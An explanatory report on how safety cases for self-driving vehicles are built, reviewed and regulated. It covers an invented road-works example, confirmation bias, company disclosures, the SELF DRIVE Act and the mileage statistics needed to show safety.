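Published frameworks seldom give enough detail to show how an argument connects to its evidence, so this section uses an invented branch of a safety case. Its claim is that an automated truck responds safely to road works. The context is one motorway route, at up to 65 mph, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain. "Safely" means that the truck stays out of the closed area, obeys the temporary speed limit and keeps a set distance from any worker. The strategy is to follow the encounter in the order it happens.

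| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The truck detects the works in time | 5,000 recordings in which the software finds the first cone at least 150 metres away | Crews place cones and signs as the rules require |
| It identifies the open path | 2,000 simulated layouts and 300 real road works, with a safety driver on board and no errors | The layouts resemble those the truck will meet |
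| It drives that path safely | Track tests with dummy workers, and logs of speed and distance | Brakes and steering respond as specified |
| It stops safely if it cannot identify the path | 500 track and simulator runs with confusing layouts | The software can tell when it is confused |
| The company notices new problems in service | Alerts for hard braking and for calls to remote assistants near road works | The trucks record and send the relevant events |

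This looks respectable, and a company could summarise it truthfully as thousands of successful tests. Here are five possible defeaters.

The cones in the recordings were clean and upright, but wind and passing lorries knock cones over on real roads. This weakens the evidence that the software can detect roadworks. The company can collect recordings of fallen cones and test again. In the meantime, the signs and barriers give the software other chances to detect the works, so the claim probably still holds.

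At some road works a worker directs traffic by hand, perhaps contradicting a temporary signal, but none of the simulated layouts included such a worker. The truck might stop and wait for a remote assistant, and a stationary truck on a motorway is a hazard. The company should either test how the truck responds to hand signals or exclude these sites from the operating domain.

A remote assistant may also be out of reach, because some stretches of the route have no mobile coverage. The claim about stopping safely has to hold there without human help. Engineers can test this by repeating the 500 runs with the connection switched off.

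The evidence from real roads is also limited. If a truck passes 300 road works without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that passes 50 road works a day would make a mistake about every other day. This defeater leaves the claim unproven, though possibly true.

An ordinary gap in a row of cones defeats the claim. Crews leave such gaps so that their own vehicles can get in and out. If the software mistakes the gap for the start of the open lane, and does so with high confidence, the subclaim about identifying the path is false. The subclaim about stopping safely does not help, because the truck stops only if the software detects its own uncertainty, and here it detects none. The truck detects the roadworks in good time, then drives smoothly and within the speed limit into an area where people are working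 on foot. Identifying the path and stopping safely both depend on the same software's assessment, so the safe stop is not the backup for mistakes about the path that it appeared to be in the diagram. Monitoring might reveal the problem, but only after a truck had entered a closed area.

More tests of the same kind would not make the claim sound. If the simulated layouts came from drawings of finished closures, without access gaps, the company would learn nothing about gaps from another 20,000 of them. It could add a check that doesn't depend on the same judgement, such as the road authority's closure plan, but it would then be assuming that the crew followed the plan. Or it could narrow the claim and route its trucks around road works until it had solved the problem. Outside this invented example, Waymo's driverless cars have had failures at road works. Aurora's stated operating domain for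 2025 includes highway work zones with cones and barriers, so it would be fair to ask Aurora about access gaps.

### Where the supplier's case meets the vehicle maker's

A company that supplies a driving stack to a vehicle maker can support only the claim that the stack drives safely if the vehicle does certain things. In the road-works branch, the software finds the first cone at 150 metres. At 65 mph, a truck covers 29 metres every second. If the software takes one second to react and the brakes then slow the truck at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 113 metres. With a heavy trailer on a wet road, the brakes might slow it at only 3 metres per second squared. The truck would then need about 170 metres and stop 20 metres beyond the first cone. The supplier's case could be correct on its own assumption about braking, and the truck maker's case could be correct that the brakes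 are legal and in good order. The truck would still stop too late because nobody had compared the two cases.

To prevent this, Wagner and Carlan want suppliers and vehicle makers to define "safety case interfaces". Each side would list what it guarantees and what it assumes, including the standards it followed, the failures it considered and the performance it requires from the other. A braking figure would belong on this list. ISO/TS 5083 similarly has one clause on assumptions about things outside the driving system and another on confirming them. Its examples include user training, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service.

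Aurora is such a supplier. It installs its system in trucks that established manufacturers have already certified to US federal standards, and says it develops the technical requirements and interfaces jointly with them. Certification is useful evidence about the truck, but Beuse and Lieu note that those standards contain no performance requirements for automated driving. Certification therefore can't show that the brakes respond as Aurora's software expects. The joint requirements have to establish that, so a reader would want to see them.

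Wayve also develops driving software, and one of its engineers co-wrote the template that Chen and colleagues propose. The template starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces it with a more testable one, that the vehicle meets all its requirements. To justify this step, it adds a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. For a supplier, that side claim is probably the weakest point, because the vehicle maker knows things about the brakes, wiring and sensor mounts that the supplier may not. The template then divides the argument by phase of development, by stage within each phase, and by factors such as people, tools and methods. None of these divisions follows the boundary between companies, so anyone using the template for a supplied stack would still have to mark which company must provide the evidence for each claim.

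Evidence can also get lost between companies. A supplier may share its conclusions but keep its test data secret, so the vehicle maker has to rely on claims it cannot check. Either company may change its product after the other has finished testing. If another firm runs the vehicles, the supplier may no longer know how they perform. Aurora's case for trucks that customers own and operate has about 550 claims, some 50 more than its case for driverless operation in general. The difference probably reflects work that someone other than Aurora now has to do properly.

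### Confirmation bias

A company writes a safety case to show that its vehicle is safe, and people looking for support for a conclusion tend to find it. The most prominent critic on this point is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies, and notes that her criticisms echo those of the official inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft.

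That aircraft was a Royal Air Force Nimrod, lost in Afghanistan in September 2006. Its safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fleet's fire risks and prevented the loss.

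A self-driving company that has driven tens of millions of good miles could easily make the same assumption. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", whose symptoms included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operate the equipment. His review had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Beuse and Lieu also worry about box-ticking, and they argue that governments should therefore not make safety cases compulsory. That conclusion suits a company that would have to comply. The Nimrod inquiry supports their worry more than their conclusion, because a voluntary case can also start from the belief that the vehicle is safe.

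Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write the case at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. The rejected premise may be partly true in the car industry, given what Loba and colleagues report about wrapping up. They add that engineers who gather evidence before structuring the argument tend to build the argument around that evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research findings that a case free of such bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

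Others doubt that confirmation bias is such a serious problem. In an email exchange, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if it mattered so much, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from it. This is a fair challenge, but those engineers mostly check designs against detailed official rules. A reviewer of a self-driving safety case often has no such rules, and so depends more on the company's own account of what matters.

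Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has engineers write defeaters, or specific doubts, into the argument and then either refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The aim is that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. In the road-works branch, the gap in the cones would appear in the diagram beside the claim it threatens, and a reviewer could see whether anyone had answered it. The method depends on somebody thinking of the gap. Chen and colleagues, who build on Assurance 2.0, count the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among its limitations.

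Companies may also have a reason to leave defeaters out. Loba and colleagues treat avoiding liability as a key motive for writing a safety argument, and expect people to scrutinise it again in liability cases. An unanswered defeater in a company's own files could help an injured person's lawyer. A company thinking mainly about such a lawsuit might prefer to omit defeaters, even though including them would make the document more useful to its engineers.

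The choice of challenger therefore matters. Wagner and Carlan invited anyone to send them defeaters for their framework, which is welcome, but outsiders can challenge only the outline, not the evidence for a particular vehicle. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a method for reviewing developers' actual cases, which includes tracing their arguments to ones that other experts have already reviewed. This should catch missing branches, but it may not catch a danger that the reviewed arguments also omit, such as the missing claim in the blizzard example that a truck will stop when it detects that it should. For that, a company needs critics with different experience and no stake in the launch date, such as a road worker, who might quickly ask about the gap in the cones.

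## Finding out who has seen and checked the full safety case

A road worker could ask about the gap in the cones only after seeing which road layouts the company had tested. That list is part of the evidence, which developers of automated driving systems generally keep private. They publish other documents about their safety cases, and readers can easily mistake one of these for the case itself.

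### Four kinds of document

A safety case framework is an outline of the claims in a safety case. An outsider can check whether it leaves out any topics and whether the lower claims, if true, would establish the higher ones. Nobody can tell from the framework whether any of the claims is true, because it contains no results.

A methodology paper explains how the company produces and judges its evidence. It might describe how engineers choose the layouts they simulate and what they count as a failure. An outsider can use this to work out whether the tests could have revealed the problem with access gaps. But a company can use a sound method, still get a bad result, and leave that result out of the paper.

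A safety report presents the company's work to the public, usually with a few favourable figures. American developers often call it a voluntary safety self-assessment, a name from NHTSA's 2017 guidance. An outsider can check some of its statements against crash reports, permits and recall filings, but there is no public record for checking a statement such as "thousands of successful simulations".

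Only the full safety case contains the evidence, and it should also record the failed tests and the risks that managers accepted. If the road worker could read it, they could check all 2,000 simulated layouts and find that none has an access gap.

### What the companies have published

Waymo has explained its methods in unusual detail. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 account as "a methods paper, not a results paper". It includes the table in which Waymo's staff write out each argument and link to internal evidence. To combat confirmation bias, Waymo added a column for limitations and one for counter-arguments, where staff record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A critic would probably learn most from these two columns, but Waymo published the table as a template, without the entries.

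The paper does outline one example, the programme that compares the car with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start. Waymo has published the details, so other researchers can examine and dispute the comparison.

Waymo claims that no other self-driving company has shared so much about how it decides on a release, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). That may well be true, but the claim is about openness on methods. Favarò and colleagues themselves caution that the quality of the arguments does not establish whether the driving system is good or bad.

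Aurora has published the upper levels of its framework and a safety report on its driverless trucks. The report describes the operating domain, so a video of an Aurora truck on an icy road would show a discrepancy worth asking about. Neither publication includes the test results behind the claims or a list of the risks that Aurora's board accepted.

Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, published its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) while it was offering supervised rides on the Las Vegas Strip and planning a driverless service. The document outlines a safety case whose main claims are that the company operates responsibly, that the vehicle copes with failures, and that it drives at least as well as a competent human. Motional says it has defined criteria for accepting risk, but it doesn't publish the thresholds. It warns in a disclaimer that the document may not fully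 match current practice.

Some of Motional's figures are hard to interpret. The company puts every major software release through "15 years worth of simulated driving". That could mean 180,000 miles, if it's based on an ordinary motorist driving 12,000 miles a year, or about 2.6 million, if it's based on driving day and night at 20 mph. Neither figure measures how difficult the simulated situations were. Motional also reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an "at-fault incident", but doesn't explain who decided fault or how many of those miles had an operator on board.

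Close reading can still raise a good question. In one passage, Motional describes remote assistance as support and not as a failsafe. In another, it says that either the car or a remote agent can start the manoeuvre to a safe stop if the car meets conditions outside its operating domain. If the safety case relies on the agent for some of those stops, it also relies on a working mobile connection. Motional may have dealt with this, since its policy allows it to suspend operations when connectivity is poor. A reader would need the full case to know whether the car can make every such stop without the agent.

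Tesla does not appear to have published a framework, a methodology paper or a safety report that sets out a safety case for its robotaxis. It may have an internal safety case, but outsiders have no argument to examine. For years it has published figures on miles between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance systems. Those figures describe a human and a machine driving together, so they can't replace an argument that the machine is safe alone. CleanTechnica contrasts Waymo's openness with Tesla's attempts to keep basic data from the public.

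### Reviewers inside the company

Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from the people who run the tests. According to Favarò and colleagues, certified safety experts who had not developed the company's safety methods lead the writing. The owners of each method then check that its description is correct, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. A writer who didn't design a test has less reason to defend it, so this arrangement should catch some mistakes, but all these people work for a company that gains from a launch.

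Motional gives more of the work to one body, a Safety Review Board of leaders from across the company. The board approves safety cases, accepts the remaining risks and makes the final decision on each release. Employees can report a danger anonymously or use a "Red Button" process to ask for an immediate halt. Motional also mentions independent assessments of its safety management, but doesn't name the assessors or give their findings.

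Internal reviewers can open the raw data and question the engineer who ran a test, which outsiders can rarely do. But a reader outside the company usually learns only that the release went ahead, and can't tell whether the reviewers asked hard questions.

### Outside assessors

An outside assessment is most useful when the assessor doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Developers usually choose and pay their assessors. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and makes the auditor's opinion public. American law doesn't require an outside assessment of a self-driving safety case, or require the assessor's opinion to be made public.

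The best-known assessment is of Waymo, which announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes (Waymo, 2025). Waymo called these the first independent audits of their kind in the industry. EVMagz, a trade news site, reports that the safety case programme complied with the international standard ISO 15026-2 and with a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group in which developers such as Motional take part.

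Those documents limit what the audit can show. ISO 15026-2 specifies which parts an assurance case must have and how they fit together, but it expressly sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a company could comply with weak evidence. The audit also covered Waymo's programme for preparing and maintaining its cases. It is useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, but it doesn't show that a particular car with particular software is safe in a particular city.

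In the same month, between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo was updating its whole fleet because its cars had been passing stopped school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). TÜV SÜD may still have done its job well, because an auditor who checks whether a company has a procedure for handling hazards may never see how the car responds to a bus.

An earlier TÜV SÜD review was narrower still. Waymo (2024) announced in December that the firm had validated its First Responder Program, through which it works with emergency crews, against industry best practice. A company can run such a programme well and still have cars that block a fire engine, so a reader should check exactly what was validated.

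Some assessments do examine actual safety cases. The method Wagner described in 2026 includes a structured process for judging the quality of the evidence, not just whether it exists. Wagner applied it to cases from several developers, but the published summary doesn't name them, so the public can't tell whose cases passed or what problems came up.

Wagner's assessments take place during development, so the developer can fix gaps before they become expensive to fix. This probably produces better safety cases. It also weakens the assessor's independence, because somebody who has suggested improvements for a year may find it awkward to reject the result. One solution is to have a different assessor make the final judgement.

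A company that wants the public to rely on an assessment could publish a short statement from the assessor. In it, the assessor would identify the vehicle, software version and operating domain, list the evidence it examined directly and the problems it found, including any still open at launch, and disclose who paid for the assessment. The company could publish all of this without revealing its source code.

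### What regulators receive, and when

Under American vehicle law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA approves nothing before sale. Those standards mostly concern equipment. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, though they would still have to stop within the same distance. A car could meet the brake standard and still fail to brake for a pedestrian. As the law firm Covington (2026) points out, the standard doesn't address whether the system brakes when it should, which NHTSA treats as a separate question.

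NHTSA learns about driving ability mostly after something goes wrong. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. In May 2026, the agency opened an investigation into Avride, another developer, after reviewing such reports and video of several incidents in Texas. It questioned whether Avride's system could competently change lanes and respond to other vehicles and stationary objects. A safety case should show before launch whether a system can do these things, but federal law did not require Avride to submit one.

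The recall over school buses followed a similar order. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 17 November 2025, and its own Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December. The report to NHTSA disclosed 12 traffic citations and no collisions. This information is valuable, and Waymo fixed the fleet quickly, but NHTSA received the formal report after Waymo had chosen and installed the remedy.

The previous administration had proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Participants would have submitted independent assessments of their safety cases. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. According to Covington, the agency noted that few companies seemed likely to join and that safety advocates considered a voluntary scheme too weak.

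Other authorities ask for evidence earlier. The last row of the table shows a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Rules | What the company provides | When | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Its own declaration that the vehicle meets federal standards; crash and recall reports | Declaration at sale, reports afterwards, other documents if NHTSA demands them | The company |
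| California | A permit application that defines the operating domain; a passenger safety plan for ride services | Before deployment | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and the utilities commission for passenger service |
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Before authorisation, with further information in service | Ministers |
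| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Design documents and safety analysis, with access for audits and tests | Before type approval, with reports in service | A national approval authority |
| UN rules of June 2026 | A safety case and an audited safety management system | Before approval, in countries that approve vehicles before sale | The national authority |
| H.R. 7390, as introduced | A safety case for each system version | If NHTSA asks | The company |

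California publishes part of what self-driving companies submit to it. For example, anyone can read Waymo's 2026 request for the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. But such a plan deals with riders and is much narrower than a safety case, which also has to cover people outside the car, such as cyclists.

In Britain, a company can also commit a crime under the Automated Vehicles Act if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it should have given. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result, and senior managers can also face prosecution. This could make defeaters harder to leave out, because an engineer who has found a problem with access gaps can point out that hiding it from the regulator may be a crime. The law is less effective against a company that never looked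 for the problem and honestly reports that it knows of none.

The EU regulation requires an authority to examine the manufacturer's safety management, its documentation and the vehicle's performance before granting approval. Testing companies such as TÜV SÜD often do the technical work, and the manufacturer usually pays them here too. But a public authority appoints them and can refuse the approval, so they have a duty to somebody other than their customer.

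The American delegation supported the UN rules, but Covington explains that they have no legal force in the United States because NHTSA would have to make its own rule. More than 60 organisations and individuals had commented on the draft to NHTSA, most of them favourably. Even if NHTSA adopts the substance of the UN rules, it could fit them into self-certification, letting manufacturers prepare the safety case without anyone's approval.

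Early access helps only if the regulator has the staff and expertise to use it. Five hundred claims with their test results would take a small team months to read, and by then the developer might have replaced the software. A regulator that sees the full safety case but checks little of it may give the public false reassurance. Under a permit or approval system, the company has to wait for an answer, so the regulator can insist on better evidence before the cars go on the road.

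### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, on 5 February 2026. The bill would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The account below uses the bill's text as introduced.

The bill would prohibit manufacturers from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless they had developed a safety case for the system. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to make this requirement a federal safety standard, with a separate case for each version of the system. Each case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of crashes, deaths or injuries.

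The required contents are fairly thorough. They include the hardware and software, the operating domain, the hazard analyses, the system's performance and the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used to judge it. The manufacturer must also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as responding to pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles, obeying traffic law, and detecting the limits of its domain. A reader with this document could check most of what published frameworks leave out.

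Under the bill, a company must finish its safety case before selling a new version of its system, but NHTSA would get the case only on request. If a company released a version in March and one of its cars hit a cyclist in June, NHTSA might not ask for the case until after the crash. The bill doesn't require an official to approve the case, an outside assessor to review it, or the company to publish it. NHTSA could fine a company that had no case, but penalising one with a poor case would be harder, because the bill leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer.

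The word "version" could also cause trouble because the bill doesn't define it. If every software update creates a new version, a developer may have to revise its safety case several times a month. If only major releases count, a small update could introduce a dangerous fault without triggering a new case. A sensible rule might depend on whether the update changes how the car drives, but the developer would then have to show that an apparently harmless change really was harmless.

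The bill would let NHTSA strengthen the system later by prescribing objective requirements for the contents of a safety case and issuing standards that define the competencies more precisely. After four years, NHTSA would have to recommend any further standards it considered necessary. The first version of the regime might therefore be mainly a duty to write things down, with real tests added over time. The text also twice mistakenly refers to a list of competencies in paragraph 5, when the list is in paragraph 4.

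The bill would also set up a national crash database and require companies to report the miles their systems drive each quarter. A crash count means little without the mileage, so this could help outsiders a great deal. But the mileage requirement would end after five years, and rules on confidential business information would limit what the public could see.

### What the states would give up

In return for the safety case, manufacturers would get pre-emption, meaning that federal law would displace state law. A state or city could not wholly or partly prohibit a manufacturer from selling a system for which it had developed a safety case. States also couldn't require their own crash reports, though they would have access to the federal data. They would keep authority over traffic law, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance and some other subjects.

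It isn't clear whether this clause would still let California refuse a permit. The clause names laws that prohibit manufacturing, selling or importing, and does not mention operating permits. A state could argue that it allows anyone to sell a robotaxi and only regulates who may run one on its streets. A manufacturer could reply that nobody will buy a robotaxi they can't operate, so the permit rule amounts to a partial ban on sales. Courts would probably have to settle the question.

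Supporters argue that national rules would replace a confusing mix of state rules. Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026) reports that Latta presented the bill as a way to settle open questions about public and passenger safety. Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chaired the subcommittee that handled the bill, argued that automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill, while unions resisted it.

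The best argument for the bill is that federal law currently requires no safety case. Even a safety case kept in the company's files would force some developers to write down their acceptance criteria and hazards, and NHTSA would know exactly what to ask for. The *AV Policy Framework* (2025) from ITS America, an industry group, asked the Department of Transportation to develop a consistent approach to required safety cases, with criteria and metrics for evaluating them. The bill adopts much of the same list of contents but sets no common measure of success.

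The main objection is that states would lose power in exchange for a document that nobody outside the company has to read. The pre-emption clause applies once a manufacturer "develops" a safety case. An earlier Senate bill, the AV START Act of 2017, was stricter after amendment because it made pre-emption depend on manufacturers submitting safety reports to NHTSA, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. That bill still failed in 2018, after opposition from senators, cities, trial lawyers, safety advocates, and groups representing cyclists and pedestrians.

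Many of the same concerns have returned. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy the technology. Senator Ed Markey, who opposed the 2018 effort, published a report in March 2026 that criticised developers for secrecy about their remote operations and called for clear federal safety benchmarks. Eno concludes that the bill's opponents may accept a federal framework in principle but object to particular language. One compromise would be to pre-empt state bans only after NHTSA or an approved assessor had reviewed the safety case.

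Supporters and opponents also draw different lessons from the same failures. When robotaxis stopped during a power cut in San Francisco, opponents could cite it as a reason for local control, and supporters as a reason for shared national standards. Both have a point, because a city knows its own streets and fire stations, but few cities can examine a learned driving model, and a software fault can affect every city at once.

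### What the liability clause preserves

Under H.R. 7390, complying with the safety case requirement or the reporting rules "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Common law is law developed through court decisions, and it includes negligence and much of product liability. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi could therefore still sue, and the company could not end the lawsuit merely by producing its safety case.

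The clause protects existing claims without creating new ones, so the cyclist would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill doesn't specify how much insurance the company needs. It also doesn't restrict contract terms that send passengers to private arbitration, which had worried trial lawyers in 2018. The cyclist might benefit indirectly, because her lawyer would know that a safety case existed for the version that hit her and could ask the court to order its disclosure.

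Clauses like this one don't stop every pre-emption argument. Federal vehicle safety law already contains a nearly identical sentence about compliance with safety standards, yet in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over a car that had no driver's airbag. A federal rule had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints, and the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would conflict with that policy. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a lap belt because preserving the manufacturer's choice of belt had not been an important aim of the rule.

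The effect of the clause would therefore depend partly on the standard NHTSA wrote. If the agency only required a safety case, a claim that the car should have had an extra sensor would probably survive. If it said that, for safety reasons, developers must remain free to choose their sensors, the company could argue that the claim conflicted with federal policy. NHTSA could reduce the uncertainty by stating which lawsuits, if any, it intended the standard to block.

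### The trucking bill and the end of the Congress

A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would cover driverless trucks such as Aurora's. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The article's title is misleading, since the full House had not voted. The bill would require the manufacturer to show through a safety case that its truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle. This standard is more definite than "no unreasonable risk", but it doesn't specify which human drivers to compare the truck with.

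Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the manufacturer would still certify its own compliance. The provisions would not cover most robotaxis. If Congress passed both bills, a company that used the same driving system in a truck and a taxi might have to meet two different definitions of safety.

H.R. 7390 has had much less support. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, had joined Latta in releasing the January draft, but Latta introduced the bill alone. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists the bill's last action as a 12 to 11 subcommittee vote on 10 February, which sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Peters and colleagues report that by mid-June the committee had not reached a bipartisan consensus, although its leaders hoped to include the bill in a larger transport package. The bill does not appear to have advanced since, and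 its September 2026 deadline for the crash database rule has passed.

Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. The trucking provisions have a clearer way forward. Representative Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee after his party's victory in the November elections, has said he will not start from scratch on the wider transport bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Campaigners want him to abandon it, partly because they expect it to speed the release of untested vehicles.

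NHTSA can act without a new statute. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* confirmed the plan for federal competency standards. These standards could give the public a result to check even if safety cases stay private. Until NHTSA issues them, an American company can launch a driverless car without showing its full safety case to any federal official.

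## Weighing the tests done before deployment

The United States has no official driving test for self-driving cars, so developers there choose and grade their own. A good safety case combines several kinds of test, because each misses dangers that another might catch.

### What each kind of test can support

In a simulation, the driving software runs in an artificial world. Engineers can stage the same near miss with a cyclist thousands of times, change the cyclist's speed a little each time, and run the whole set again after a software change. The results are good evidence about situations the engineers thought of, provided the artificial world behaves like the real one. Waymo (2020) reported more than 20 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation. Adding the two figures would be misleading, since a simulated mile contains few surprises that the engineers didn't put there.

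A replay runs new software on sensor recordings from a real drive, so it is a good test of whether the software detects a cyclist. It works less well once the new software drives differently from the car that made the recording. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The human operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In a replay without the operator, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind hits it because it can't react. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo replaces the recorded driver with a model of one. The result then depends on that model.

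Track tests expose the real vehicle to a staged danger, such as a dummy that moves out from behind a parked van. They are the best check on brakes and sensors, but they are slow, and nobody can safely stage a high-speed crash with people in the other car.

Engineers can also reconstruct fatal crashes from police records and put the automated car in the place of one of the drivers. These situations occur on real roads, but they all arose from human driving, so they can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

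Supervised driving on public roads exposes the system to real traffic, including events nobody planned. But the operator takes over when a situation looks dangerous, so the crash record reflects the combined performance of the human and the machine. In 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with an operator, Waymo's cars made contact with something 18 times. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over and found another 29 contacts.

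### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes deaths at a true rate of r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving N miles without one is (1 − r)^N. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rN).

A company with no deaths on its record may just have been lucky. To find the worst rate that luck could plausibly hide, statisticians set the chance of a clean record at 5%:

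e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = 2.996, so r ≈ 3/N

If a system passes N trials without a failure, the upper bound on its true failure rate is 3/N at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have given it less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Engineers call this the rule of three. It gives the 1% upper bound on the error rate of the truck that passed 300 road works.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in the first half of 2026. That is about one per 98 million miles, an improvement on the one per 74 million that Koopman and Widen used. At the new rate, a company would have to drive 294 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than the average. If there were one death, the distance would rise to about 465 million miles.

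The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving vehicles had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone.

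Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could collect enough miles in only six weeks. But a company can't responsibly put that many driverless cars on the road to find out whether they are safe. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, compares this to certifying an airliner. Most large airliners turn out to have low accident rates, but before a new type carries any passengers, the regulator has to decide whether it will be one of the rare exceptions.

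### Why a modest improvement is so hard to prove

Driving 294 million miles without a death is also a hard test to pass. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing, and a system 20% safer would have about a 9% chance. Even a system ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. Developers who expect some deaths need instead to compare the number of deaths with the number human drivers would have caused.

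If a system is 20% safer than human drivers, it would cause about 43 deaths over 5.3 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. Counts of this size typically vary by six or seven either way by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Over 500 million miles, the expected counts would be about four and five, which are too close to tell apart.

| What the company wants to show, at 95% confidence | Expected deaths in the test | Miles at the 2013 rate | Miles at the 2026 rate |
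|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate below ten times the human average | 0 | 28 million | 29 million |
| Death rate no higher than the human average | 0 | 275 million | 294 million |
| Death rate 20% below the human average | about 43 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 96 | 8.8 billion | 9.4 billion |

The 275 million and 8.8 billion figures are Kalra and Paddock's, and the rest follow from their method. At the mileage in the third row, a system that is truly 20% safer has only an even chance of proving it. For an 80% chance, it would need about 12 billion miles. A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate, and a system that halved the death rate would have an even chance of showing it in a little under a billion.

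A company can therefore rule out a disastrous system long before it can prove that a system is slightly better than human drivers. It can also learn about minor crashes much sooner, because they are common. By the rule of three, it needs only about 4 million miles without a reported injury to test a system against the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. But a system that causes few minor crashes may still cause too many deadly ones, for example if it reliably avoids parked cars but fails to recognise a person lying in the road.

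### Waymo's system against an attentive driver

Since no developer could drive billions of miles before launch, Waymo also tested its system on past fatal crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, compared the system with a computer model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, a standard no real person always meets.

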